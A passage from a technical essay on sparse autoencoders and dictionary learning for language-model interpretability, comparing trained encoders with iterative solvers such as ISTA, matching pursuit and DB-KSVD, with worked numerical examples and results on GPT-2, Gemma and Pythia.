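Resampling reduced the number of dead features but did not eliminate them. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 features never fired on 100 million examples. The problem tends to get worse with size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting each detector as a copy of its atom and adding a loss term that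 trains dead features to rebuild the error left by the live ones.

### One set of weights or two

Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, which means they used the atoms themselves as detectors, so W is D with its rows and columns swapped. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction is "the feature". It didn't hurt performance on the residual stream, but on MLP activations it reduced performance somewhat, and separate weights kept more features alive.

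Separate detector weights can avoid false positives that tied weights produce. Suppose the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains one unit of d₁ and nothing else. The tied detector for d₂ outputs d₂·d₁ = 0.6, even though d₂ is absent. A separate detector w₂ = (0, 1.25) outputs 0 for d₁ and 1 for d₂. In an overcomplete dictionary, a detector can't be orthogonal to every other atom, but it can respond less to the atoms most likely to cause false positives.

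Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied and found that a feature's detector can point in a different direction from its atom. Three of their features respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and these features have similar atoms but detectors that point further apart. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports a replication on another one-layer model, in which the median cosine similarity between a feature's detector and its atom was only 0.5.

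The extra freedom of untied weights may also do harm. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* studies cases where the atom for one feature fires too weakly or not at all because a second feature that tends to occur with it is present. In its toy models, tying the weights solved the problem. Untied weights let a detector shift away from another feature to avoid false alarms, but presumably they also let it learn to stay off when it should fire, so it isn't settled whether untied weights are better.

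### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

The L1 penalty reduces strong coefficients by λ/2 even when the encoder is perfect, an effect known as shrinkage. An imperfect encoder can shrink them further. In the example above, the tied detector for d₂ outputs 1 when one unit of d₂ is present alone and 0.6 when only d₁ is present. A bias of −0.6 removes the false activation but also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.4.

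Both effects would have mattered little to Faruqui and colleagues, whose word codes performed slightly better after they changed every non-zero coefficient to 1. The effects matter much more when the reconstruction is put back into a running network, because an activation of the wrong size can change the output.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that the encoder both decides which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, so their gated autoencoder computes two values for each feature and applies the L1 penalty only to the gate value. If the gate value is above zero, the feature is on, and the other value gives its coefficient.

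The gate in a gated autoencoder is either on or off, so it provides no gradient for training. The training loss instead penalises the positive part of the gate's value before it is thresholded. The loss also includes a second reconstruction task that uses only these gate values, which increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as the baseline for similar reconstruction quality.

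Gao and colleagues got rid of the penalty altogether with a rule called TopK, from an autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013. If aᵢ is the encoder's reading for feature i, after adding the bias if there is one, the main alternatives are

ReLU: αᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > 0, and otherwise 0

TopK: αᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ is among the k largest readings, and otherwise 0

JumpReLU: αᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and otherwise 0

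With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, and training minimises only the squared error. Gao and colleagues tested trained autoencoders for shrinkage by keeping each input's active features fixed and finding the coefficients that best reconstructed the input. These coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's in ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but showed no such bias in TopK autoencoders.

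TopK's weakness is that it assigns every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated its context. Arora and colleagues' fixed limit of five atoms per word had the same flaw.

JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary, because each feature has its own threshold θᵢ. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 turns the false reading of 0.6 into 0 and leaves the correct reading of 1 unchanged. The same threshold would also miss half a unit of d₂ on its own, so the choice of threshold matters. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains the thresholds with a penalty on L0, the number of active features, instead of L1.

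A count has no useful gradient, because moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the count for a given input. The average over many inputs does change, since a few have readings close to the threshold. Raising the threshold switches the feature off for those inputs, which loses some accuracy but lowers the penalty by λ for each. The threshold should rise as long as the reduction in penalty outweighs the loss of accuracy. The method estimates this balance from inputs whose readings fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

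JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B more accurately than gated autoencoders at the same sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK autoencoders. A gated autoencoder that shares its detector directions between the two readings computes the same function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, so they differ in how they are trained. TopK also remains in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses it specifically to avoid shrinkage.

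### What researchers can do with an atom in a running model

A language model's final step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, researchers can multiply an atom by the weights between the MLP and the output to see which scores it raises. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that fires on Arabic script. The feature had almost no effect on most tokens' scores, but it greatly raised the scores of a separate group made up of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. A feature that fires on DNA sequences raised the scores of tokens such as AGT and GCC.

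The scores show what a feature could do, and researchers ablate the feature to see what it does in a given text. They subtract αᵢdᵢ from the activation and run the rest of the model. The model predicted Arabic text less well without the Arabic feature. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on some apostrophes, the score that fell most was for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in words like "let's".

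Researchers can also steer a model by turning a feature up. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. In such tests, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using features from the middle of its residual stream. They report that changing features related to deception, sycophancy and bias influenced its output.

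Researchers can also ask what makes a feature fire. Cunningham and colleagues traced a feature in the last layer that predicts closing parentheses. They took 20 contexts in which it was at least half as active as its maximum, then ablated the features of the previous layer one at a time and ranked them by how much the parenthesis feature's activation fell. Repeating this for the most important features, layer by layer, gives a tree of causes, a simple example of a circuit. Using the model's weights to infer connections between the last two layers, without running the model, took less computation but revealed nothing meaningful.

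Researchers would learn little from these interventions if removing any direction changed all of the model's output. Gao and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by ablating one feature at a time and measuring how the output scores changed at the ablated position and later ones. Ablating a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

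The features might still reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each of their transformer's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the features it found fired on a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Passing text through the shuffled network did not produce the features they had seen in the trained one.

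### Patching features from one sentence into another

The most controlled of these early experiments is Cunningham and colleagues' work on indirect object identification, a task that other researchers had already studied in detail. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob went to the store and Alice gave a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". A second version of the sentence replaces Bob with Vanessa. The researchers measured how many features they had to copy from the second sentence into the first before the model responded as it would to the second.

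They used layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and dictionaries trained on about 7 million activations. They first ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and saved the code at every token position. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence up to layer 11 and replaced each activation x with

x′ = x + Σ (ᾱⱼ − αⱼ)dⱼ

where αⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in the Bob sentence, ᾱⱼ is its coefficient in the Vanessa sentence, and the sum covers only the features they chose to patch. The model then ran to the end. They measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those for the Vanessa sentence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. An existing algorithm for finding circuits ranked the features, using 50 test examples, so that each additional patch usually brought the predictions closer.

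For comparison, they did the same with directions from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds dense directions at right angles, and with a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty. The sparse dictionaries reached the same divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations than PCA. The dictionary trained without the penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity.

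The sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target as less sparse ones could, however many features the researchers patched. In the formula, patching every feature gives the reconstruction of the Vanessa activation plus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct in the Bob activation, so a dictionary that reconstructs less leaves more of the Bob activation in place. A related test shows how much a code can miss. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

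### New uses for an old algorithm?

All of these experiments would work as well with a dictionary from a solver as with one from an autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionaries with PCA but not with a dictionary from a solver, so their result is evidence for sparse dictionaries in general. Yun and colleagues could have run similar tests on their BERT dictionary in 2021. The parts of modern sparse autoencoders are not new either, since TopK autoencoders date from 2013 and Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the JumpReLU function from a 2019 paper. The objection that sparse autoencoders are not a new kind of instrument is therefore correct if "instrument" means the algorithm.

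The view that sparse autoencoders are a new kind of instrument is less convincing if an instrument also includes a way of telling whether it works. In sparse coding, the best code for a given dictionary is by definition the one that minimises the objective. For interpretability researchers, the objective is a substitute for the real goal of finding the network's variables, and optimising it too far makes the result useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited atoms, using one per input, could rebuild everything perfectly and reveal no structure. A good score on the objective therefore can't show that the atoms are the network's variables.

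I doubt that any current dictionary contains those variables. In Conjecture's artificial data, where true features existed, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over a range of penalties and then jumped. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar bend when they traded sparsity against accuracy in real models, but found only smooth curves, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. But Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and matched each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features therefore recur more reliably than neurons do, though Bricken and colleagues stay neutral on whether models are really made of them. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous ways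 to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

The crosscoder, a later design, moves further from the original sparse coding problem. It computes one sparse code from the activations of several layers and uses that code to reconstruct them all, so each feature has a separate direction in every layer. Researchers can then count a feature once when it persists from layer to layer. The method is still ordinary sparse coding in one sense, since the activations of all the layers could be joined into one long input vector.

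A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its atoms describe what the layer outputs, its detectors describe what the layer responds to, and together they approximate a step of the network's computation. The argument from the parts of an SAE fails for a transcoder because a researcher cannot replace the encoder with a solver. The solver would need the MLP's output to find the code, but the code is meant to predict that output from the input.

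## Solving for each code or predicting it

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, unlike a transcoder, a solver can replace the encoder, so each code can be either solved for or predicted by a trained network. Most of the older language papers used a solver, while most of the newer ones use a trained encoder. The choice affects how much compute the codes take, how good they are and possibly which atoms training finds.

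### Codes kept in a table

Faruqui and colleagues had a fixed vocabulary, so they could train every word's coefficients as parameters, alongside the dictionary. Training produced a table of codes with one column per word, but no procedure for coding a new vector, so a word missing from the table would need its own optimisation.

Ordinary gradient descent does this badly because it rarely brings a coefficient to exactly zero. Faruqui and colleagues instead combined AdaGrad, which sets a separate step size for each number it trains, with a technique known as regularised dual averaging. For each coefficient a, the algorithm keeps ḡ, the average gradient of the reconstruction error over all the steps so far. (The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as a rises.) The update is

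a = 0 if |ḡ| ≤ λ

a = −sign(ḡ) × s × (|ḡ| − λ) otherwise

where s is the step size. A coefficient therefore stays at zero unless changing it would, on average, reduce the error faster than it adds to the penalty. In the non-negative version, any negative result also becomes zero.

For a fixed vocabulary, researchers have to fill the table of codes only once, but a table would not work for a language model. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, so a table for their main dictionary of 4,096 atoms would have about 33 trillion entries. An encoder for the same dictionary needs about 2 million weights (4,096 × 512). A language model also produces new activations whenever it reads new text, so the table would never be complete.

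### Codes from a solver

A solver needs only the dictionary and the vector, and it works out the code on demand. Yun and colleagues did this for BERT with FISTA, a faster version of an algorithm called ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, set out both algorithms. For the objective ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ with non-negative codes, ISTA usually starts from α = 0 and repeats two steps:

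β = α + 2ηDᵀ(x − Dα)

new α = max(β − ηλ, 0)

The vector x − Dα is the residual, the part of x that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its dot product with every atom, so the first step raises the coefficients of atoms that point along the residual. The step size is η. The second step, the soft threshold, subtracts ηλ from every coefficient and replaces negative results with zero.

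The three atoms from the start, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show why this takes many iterations. For x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the best code uses only d₃, with a coefficient of 4.5. With η = ¼, the first iteration gives the coefficients 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, because all three atoms point partly along x. The second gives 1.2, 1.725 and 2.3. The solver keeps moving weight from d₁ and d₂ to d₃ in small steps, until the coefficient of d₁ reaches zero at iteration 42 and that of d₂ at iteration 46.

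FISTA speeds this up with momentum. It takes the gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change:

αₖ + cₖ(αₖ − αₖ₋₁), with cₖ = (tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁

where t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. The factor cₖ starts at 0 and approaches 1, so the solver gathers speed as it goes.

Yun and colleagues found that FISTA usually converged within 300 iterations on BERT's activations, but they ran 1,000 to be safe. They solved for the codes of 200 vectors at a time, adjusted the dictionary by one step, and repeated this 200,000 times. The whole run produced 40 million codes and took about two days on one graphics card. At that rate, 8 billion codes would take more than a year. The comparison is rough because the vectors and dictionaries differ and a laboratory can use many cards.

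Matching pursuit is a greedier solver for problems that limit the number of atoms instead of penalising the L1 norm. It starts with the whole vector as the residual, finds the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, adds that dot product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts that multiple of the atom from the residual. It repeats this until the code reaches the limit on atoms. For x = (3, 4) it picks d₃ with coefficient 5 and finishes after one step. It can't undo a bad early choice, though later atoms can partly correct it.

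### Codes from an encoder

Starting from zero, the first iteration of ISTA gives

α = max(2ηDᵀx − ηλ, 0)

Suppose a solver minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² + λΣᵢzᵢ over nonnegative codes z by proximal gradient descent. Starting from z = 0 with step size η, its first iteration gives ReLU(Wx + b), where W = 2ηDᵀ and every bias is −ηλ. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same form. Training can find better values for W and b than these, but the encoder still computes each code in only one pass.

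SPINE used a one-pass encoder of this kind on word vectors in 2017. Seven years earlier, Gregor and LeCun had trained a network called LISTA to imitate a solver in a few passes. Evtimova and LeCun used a version of it that computes

u = Ux + b, then α = ReLU(u), then repeatedly α = ReLU(u + Sα)

This update is exactly ISTA if U = 2ηDᵀ, S = I − 2ηDᵀD (where I is the identity matrix) and every entry of b is −ηλ. LISTA instead learns U, S and b so that it needs only a few passes where ISTA needs many.

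Evtimova and LeCun, who worked on images, kept the solver during training, running FISTA on each batch and training the encoder to match its codes. They started FISTA from the encoder's predictions and penalised codes that were far from them, so that FISTA would find codes the encoder could learn to predict. After training, the encoder computed the codes without FISTA.

A modern sparse autoencoder does not use a solver. Its encoder learns only from the reconstruction error and the sparsity rule, with no correct codes to copy. Training therefore takes little compute, but it does not measure how far the encoder's codes are from the best ones for the same dictionary, a difference known as the amortisation gap.

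### Why Bricken and colleagues chose an encoder

Scale was one reason to predict codes with an encoder instead of solving for each one. Each iteration of ISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to rebuild the vector and once to compare the residual with the atoms, while an encoder needs only one multiplication of that size. A solver that runs for 300 iterations therefore does about 600 times as much arithmetic per code. Bricken and colleagues wanted very large datasets because they found that training on more activations made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

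They also report that standard dictionary learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting", meaning that the methods fit the training data in ways that did not carry over to new data. This may also be a problem of scale, because a slow solver restricts researchers to small samples, which a large dictionary can easily overfit. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result for dictionary learning with random coefficients and noise, in which the number of samples needed grows at least with the square of the number of atoms, so doubling the dictionary would require at least four times the data.

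Bricken and colleagues' other reason for using a sparse autoencoder was that solvers might be "too strong" and find features the model can't access. They point out that finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, and that a neural network certainly isn't solving an NP-hard problem when it uses its own activations. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so they expect it to be about as good as the model at recovering features from superposition.

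### A case that one pass can't handle

A small example shows what an encoder can miss. Three atoms of length 1 lie in the plane at 120° to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. Every vector in the example is a sum of one or two of these atoms with positive coefficients.

A solver can recover every code. Because the three atoms sum to zero, codes that reconstruct the same vector exactly differ only by a constant added to all three coefficients. Among non-negative codes, the L1 norm is lowest when that constant is as small as possible, which leaves at least one coefficient at zero. The solver therefore finds the correct codes, (1, 0, 0) for d₁ and (1, 1, 0) for d₁ + d₂.

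Now try to build a detector ReLU(w·x + b) for d₁. It should output 1 for d₁, for d₁ + d₂ and for d₁ + d₃, and 0 for d₂. The first three requirements are

w·d₁ + b = 1

w·d₁ + w·d₂ + b = 1

w·d₁ + w·d₃ + b = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the others gives w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. Since d₂ and d₃ point in different directions in a plane, only w = 0 satisfies both, and then b = 1. The detector outputs 1 for every input, so it also fires on d₂. JumpReLU doesn't help, because it outputs the same w·x + b whenever that value is above the threshold.

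One compromise is to use each atom as its own detector, with no bias. The detector for d₁ then outputs 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂, but only ½ for d₁ + d₂, because d₂ points partly away from d₁. The encoder picks the right atoms for this sum but gets their amounts wrong.

More passes correct the error. If each detector receives the other coefficients from the previous pass, it can add back half of each to make up for what those atoms subtracted. The coefficient of d₁ in d₁ + d₂ then goes from ½ to ¾ to ⅞ and approaches 1. This procedure is ISTA with no penalty and η = ½.

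### The theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Suppose a dictionary projects N sources (true features) into M dimensions, where M is less than N, and up to K sources are active at once, where K is at least 2. Even if M is large enough and the atoms are spread out well enough for a solver to recover every code, no encoder made of one linear map followed by ReLU can recover every code.

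The proof uses a table of the encoder's readings before the ReLU, with one row for each of the N sources fed in alone and one column for each of the N readings. In row i, the reading for source i must equal that source's true size, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. When sources i and j are fed in together, the readings are the sum of their two rows, because the encoder is linear before the ReLU. The reading for source i must still equal its true size, so source j must contribute exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so every entry off the diagonal is zero and the table has rank N. But the encoder computes the table from vectors with M dimensions, so the rank can't exceed M, which is a contradiction because M is less than N.

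The proof requires K to be at least 2, because the compromise detector in the plane is always right if only one atom is ever active.

The theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case, so it holds even if the encoder gets only one code slightly wrong. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier results in which shallow ReLU autoencoders that start close to the true dictionary identify the active atoms of typical inputs with high probability. The theorem also does not cover encoders with several passes, such as LISTA. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, adds that a standard sparse autoencoder solves the dictionary learning problem exactly in some settings. The theorem therefore establishes that a gap exists, but measuring its size in practice requires experiments.

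### How large the gap is on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a sparse coding solver and with an encoder that had an extra hidden layer (an MLP encoder). They used artificial data with 16 sources, 3 of them active at a time, in vectors of 8 dimensions. They also tested inference-time optimisation, in which a solver computes the codes using an autoencoder's trained dictionary. To score the codes, they matched each true source to a learned feature and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

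In the easiest test, the encoders learned from the true codes. The widest MLP encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the sparse autoencoder's encoder, so the latter's form limits its performance, not only a poor training signal. The difference was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 sources, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. In a test that supplied the true dictionary instead, the MLP encoder again did nearly 10% better, and inference-time optimisation did best.

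In the hardest test, which is the closest to real use, the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods. Both sparse coding and the MLP encoder found dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the sparse autoencoder did. So, at least on this data, a one-pass encoder changes the atoms that training finds. Inference-time optimisation lost its advantage in this test and did about as well as the autoencoder it started from.

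Sparse coding kept its advantage for almost every combination of sizes that O'Neill and colleagues tried. The advantage was largest where theory predicts that recovery is possible, and smaller when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models. LARS, a standard solver, did even better than their own simple one.

The comparison seems to favour the solver because the true coefficients came from a normal distribution. About half of them were negative, and a ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers. Part of the ReLU encoder's deficit may therefore come from this mismatch instead of the amortisation gap. The MLP encoder had the same limitation, so its lead over the sparse autoencoder is less affected by the mismatch.

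### The test on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 16,896 atoms for 768-dimensional vectors. The iterative method was a "locally competitive algorithm" that took 100 gradient steps to find the codes for each batch. To see how interpretable the features were, they had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each dictionary and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fire. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 if the predictions are perfect.

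| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Dead features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative method | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The iterative method rebuilt the activations least accurately, but it also used about half as many features. None of its coefficients was exactly zero, and the figure of 18.6 counts only those above 0.00001. Each method had only one setting, so we can't tell whether the iterative method's codes were worse or just sparser. O'Neill and colleagues say they did not optimise the method for an experiment of this size and that poor training probably explains its low score. Solvers may therefore still have an advantage on real activations.

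The MLP encoder did better than the sparse autoencoder on every measure except dead features. O'Neill and colleagues have no explanation for the MLP's much higher F1 score. They also warn that tests based on the tokens where a feature fires most strongly can miss what it does when it fires less strongly.

### Can a solver be too strong?

O'Neill and colleagues use these results to answer Bricken and colleagues' worry. They argue that a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP layers, so a one-layer encoder is too restrictive to take them apart. They also say the MLP encoder's scores refute the assumption that only simple encoders give interpretable features.

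The reply doesn't fully address the concern of Bricken and colleagues, which was about what the model can read from an activation. The number of layers that produced the activation has little bearing on that. In the example with three atoms, a solver gives d₁ a coefficient of 1 in the vector d₁ + d₂, while a neuron that uses d₁ as its detector receives only ½. If the next layer consists of such neurons, ½ better describes what is available to the model, even though 1 is the true amount. The F1 scores don't resolve this either, because a description may predict perfectly when a feature fires even if the model doesn't use that feature.

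But there are better replies to the worry. NP-hardness applies to finding the sparsest exact code, which practical solvers don't attempt. FISTA solves the easier L1 problem, and each iteration is a matrix multiplication and a threshold, much like a network layer. A model with many layers left to run could carry out a few such iterations. Even a single MLP layer adds up the outputs of many neurons, so it can approximate functions that no single neuron can compute. O'Neill and colleagues' MLP encoder also has one hidden layer, so it computes the same kind of function as an MLP layer inside the model. The worry is most serious for the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, where only a linear map follows the activations they decomposed.

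A direct test would take the features that a solver finds and a one-pass encoder misses, remove them from a running model, and check whether the output changes as expected from their descriptions. O'Neill and colleagues tested only the descriptions. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that overly strong solvers are a danger, but there is no clear example.

### Solvers return

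In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers tried inference-time optimisation on language models. They used gradient pursuit, which is similar to matching pursuit but also readjusts the coefficients of the atoms it has already chosen.

The team compared gradient pursuit with two fixes that need less compute. One let the encoder choose the atoms and optimised only their coefficients, and the other rescaled the encoder's coefficients to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than both. Optimising the coefficients would have been enough if the encoder had chosen the right atoms and only got their coefficients wrong, as in the example with three atoms. Real encoders therefore seem to choose some wrong atoms too.

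The matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE), another 2025 design, uses the solver during training as well. Its encoder picks one atom, subtracts that atom's contribution, and picks the next based on what is left. It can therefore detect a feature that a stronger one was hiding. Its designers report that it recovers hierarchical concepts that existing autoencoders fail to capture. They conclude that it isn't enough to look for features that a single linear reading can detect, which is nearly the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues concluded. After training, researchers can also change the sparsity by running the encoder for more or fewer steps, without learning a new dictionary.

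Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, used a solver but did not train the atoms. They go through a set of activations and use matching pursuit to rebuild each one from the atoms collected so far. If the error is above a threshold, the activation itself becomes a new atom. This takes 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, even with a solver, because it avoids gradient training. They used it on Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each atom is the activation at a known place in a known text, so researchers can also compare the dictionaries of different models.

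### K-SVD at the scale of language models

The most direct challenge to the argument from scale is DB-KSVD, a faster 2025 version of K-SVD, the classic dictionary learning algorithm from 2006. K-SVD alternates between two steps. It first finds a code for every vector, for instance by matching pursuit, and then updates the atoms one by one. For each atom, it takes the vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. It then replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits what remains, and updates the coefficients to match. Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means, a standard clustering method, in which each vector can belong to several clusters at once.

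Valentin and colleagues made K-SVD faster mainly by avoiding repeated work. Matching pursuit computes the dot product of the residual with every atom each time it chooses an atom. Their version computes the dot products between all pairs of atoms in advance, so when it subtracts an atom from the residual, it can update the residual's dot products with a vector subtraction. They also update many atoms at the same time on separate processor cores. This differs slightly from the original algorithm but converges about as well.

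They learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Learning the smaller dictionary with 20 atoms per activation took about 8 minutes, while they estimate ordinary K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days. Their fastest reported time for a batch of 65,536 activations was 5.5 seconds. At that speed, it is feasible to use a solver even on 8 billion activations, since one pass would take about eight days on a single large server.

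The dictionaries were tested on six measures from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD did better than the standard ReLU autoencoder on every measure except automated interpretation and one setting of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. It roughly matched the newer kinds of autoencoder, except on automated interpretation. Results on a second language model, Pythia-160M, were similar.

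The weak result on automated interpretation may come from near-duplicate atoms. Many atoms in the smaller dictionary pointed in almost the same direction as another atom, and a solver has no good way to choose between two such atoms. Valentin and colleagues reduced the duplication by learning the atoms in groups, fitting each group to what the earlier groups left unexplained. This improved the interpretation scores with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms but not with one of 16,384, and it slightly worsened two other measures.

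On SAEBench, each method computed codes in its own way, so differences in scores could come from the atoms or the codes. Valentin and colleagues separated the two on DINOv2, an image model, by using matching pursuit to compute codes for both the DB-KSVD and autoencoder dictionaries. With the larger version of the model and 32 atoms per image, the DB-KSVD dictionary explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations and the autoencoder's dictionary 79.4%. Their interpretation scores were almost the same, at 0.802 and 0.797. The autoencoder's atoms matched individual concepts better, scoring 0.932 to 0.893 on sparse probing with a single feature. These results are consistent with a one-pass encoder favouring atoms that are easy to detect on their own, though the test doesn't establish the cause. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% for the autoencoder,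 so many DB-KSVD atoms have to represent two opposite meanings.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that the two methods score similarly, despite their differences, because both are close to the best possible result. They may be right, but the tests could also be too coarse to tell the dictionaries apart. In its account of the work, Stanford AI Lab quotes both of Bricken and colleagues' reasons for using an encoder but answers only the one about scale.

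Solvers have limits of their own. A standard theorem guarantees that they find the right code if the number of active atoms k satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms. Even if 4,096 atoms were spread out as evenly as possible in 2,304 dimensions, μ would be at least 0.0138, and the guarantee would stop at 36 active atoms. For 16,384 atoms it would stop at 26. Valentin and colleagues used up to 80, and their smaller dictionaries contain near-duplicates, for which μ is close to 1 and the guarantee is worthless. Solvers often succeed well beyond the guaranteed range, but nobody can assume that a solver's code for a real activation is the true one.

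### Problems that a perfect solver would keep

Some recent work uses a sparse coding problem to define what an encoder should compute. Mencattini and colleagues wrote a new sparse coding problem for images, with added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share atoms. Solving it would require a separate optimisation for every image, so they trained an encoder to approximate the solution. On artificial data, their autoencoder recovered the true concepts better than standard autoencoders did in 288 of 300 settings, an improvement that came from changing the problem instead of solving the old one more exactly.

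Dorrell studied what dictionary learning would produce if there were no amortisation gap, and found that several known faults of sparse autoencoders would remain. For example, he found that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another feature is. Suppose that a model has one direction for base64 text and another, at right angles to it, that is active only for letters within base64 text. Representing a letter with both atoms, each with coefficient 1, adds 2 to the L1 penalty. A single atom that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The objective is therefore lower for a dictionary in which the general base64 atom switches off whenever the letter atom is on, even though the letter is still base64 text.

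This is feature absorption, and here it is caused by the objective, not the encoder. Even a perfect solver would find the same atoms, because they score better. Dorrell also checked real sparse autoencoders against his conditions for an optimal dictionary. They met the conditions on their training data, but failed more and more as the test data became less like it.

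## Word vectors or activations inside a model

A dictionary can only describe what the data vectors contain, however researchers compute the codes. Most of the older papers decomposed one vector per word form. Yun and colleagues, like most interpretability researchers since, decomposed vectors from inside a model, one for each occurrence of a token. This choice affects which features a dictionary can contain and what those features are evidence of.

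### From word types to token occurrences

The sentence "the cat saw the dog" has five word tokens but four word types, because "the" occurs twice. GloVe and word2vec store one vector per type, so a vocabulary of 400,000 words gives 400,000 vectors, however long the training corpus is. A transformer computes a vector for each token at every layer, so a 12-layer model produces 60 vectors for this sentence, and its vectors for the two occurrences of "the" differ.

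A transformer partly separates a word's senses before a sparse autoencoder is applied to its activations. Arora and colleagues' dictionary had to separate the senses of "tie" from a single static vector that combined them. In a transformer, "tie" starts with the same vector in a sentence about shirts and in a football report, but the layers add information from the surrounding words, so the two vectors move apart.

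This added information also allows new kinds of features. A model's activation vector at one position can encode that the text is a quotation, or that the same phrase appeared earlier. A static word vector can't encode either fact, because neither is a property of the word itself.

Word frequency also matters more for dictionaries trained on activations than for those trained on word vectors. A table of word vectors contains "the" once and "xylophone" once, so Zhang and colleagues had to deliberately sample common words more often. In running English text, about one word in twenty is "the". Training a dictionary on token occurrences therefore rewards reconstructing common words well more than learning rare ones.

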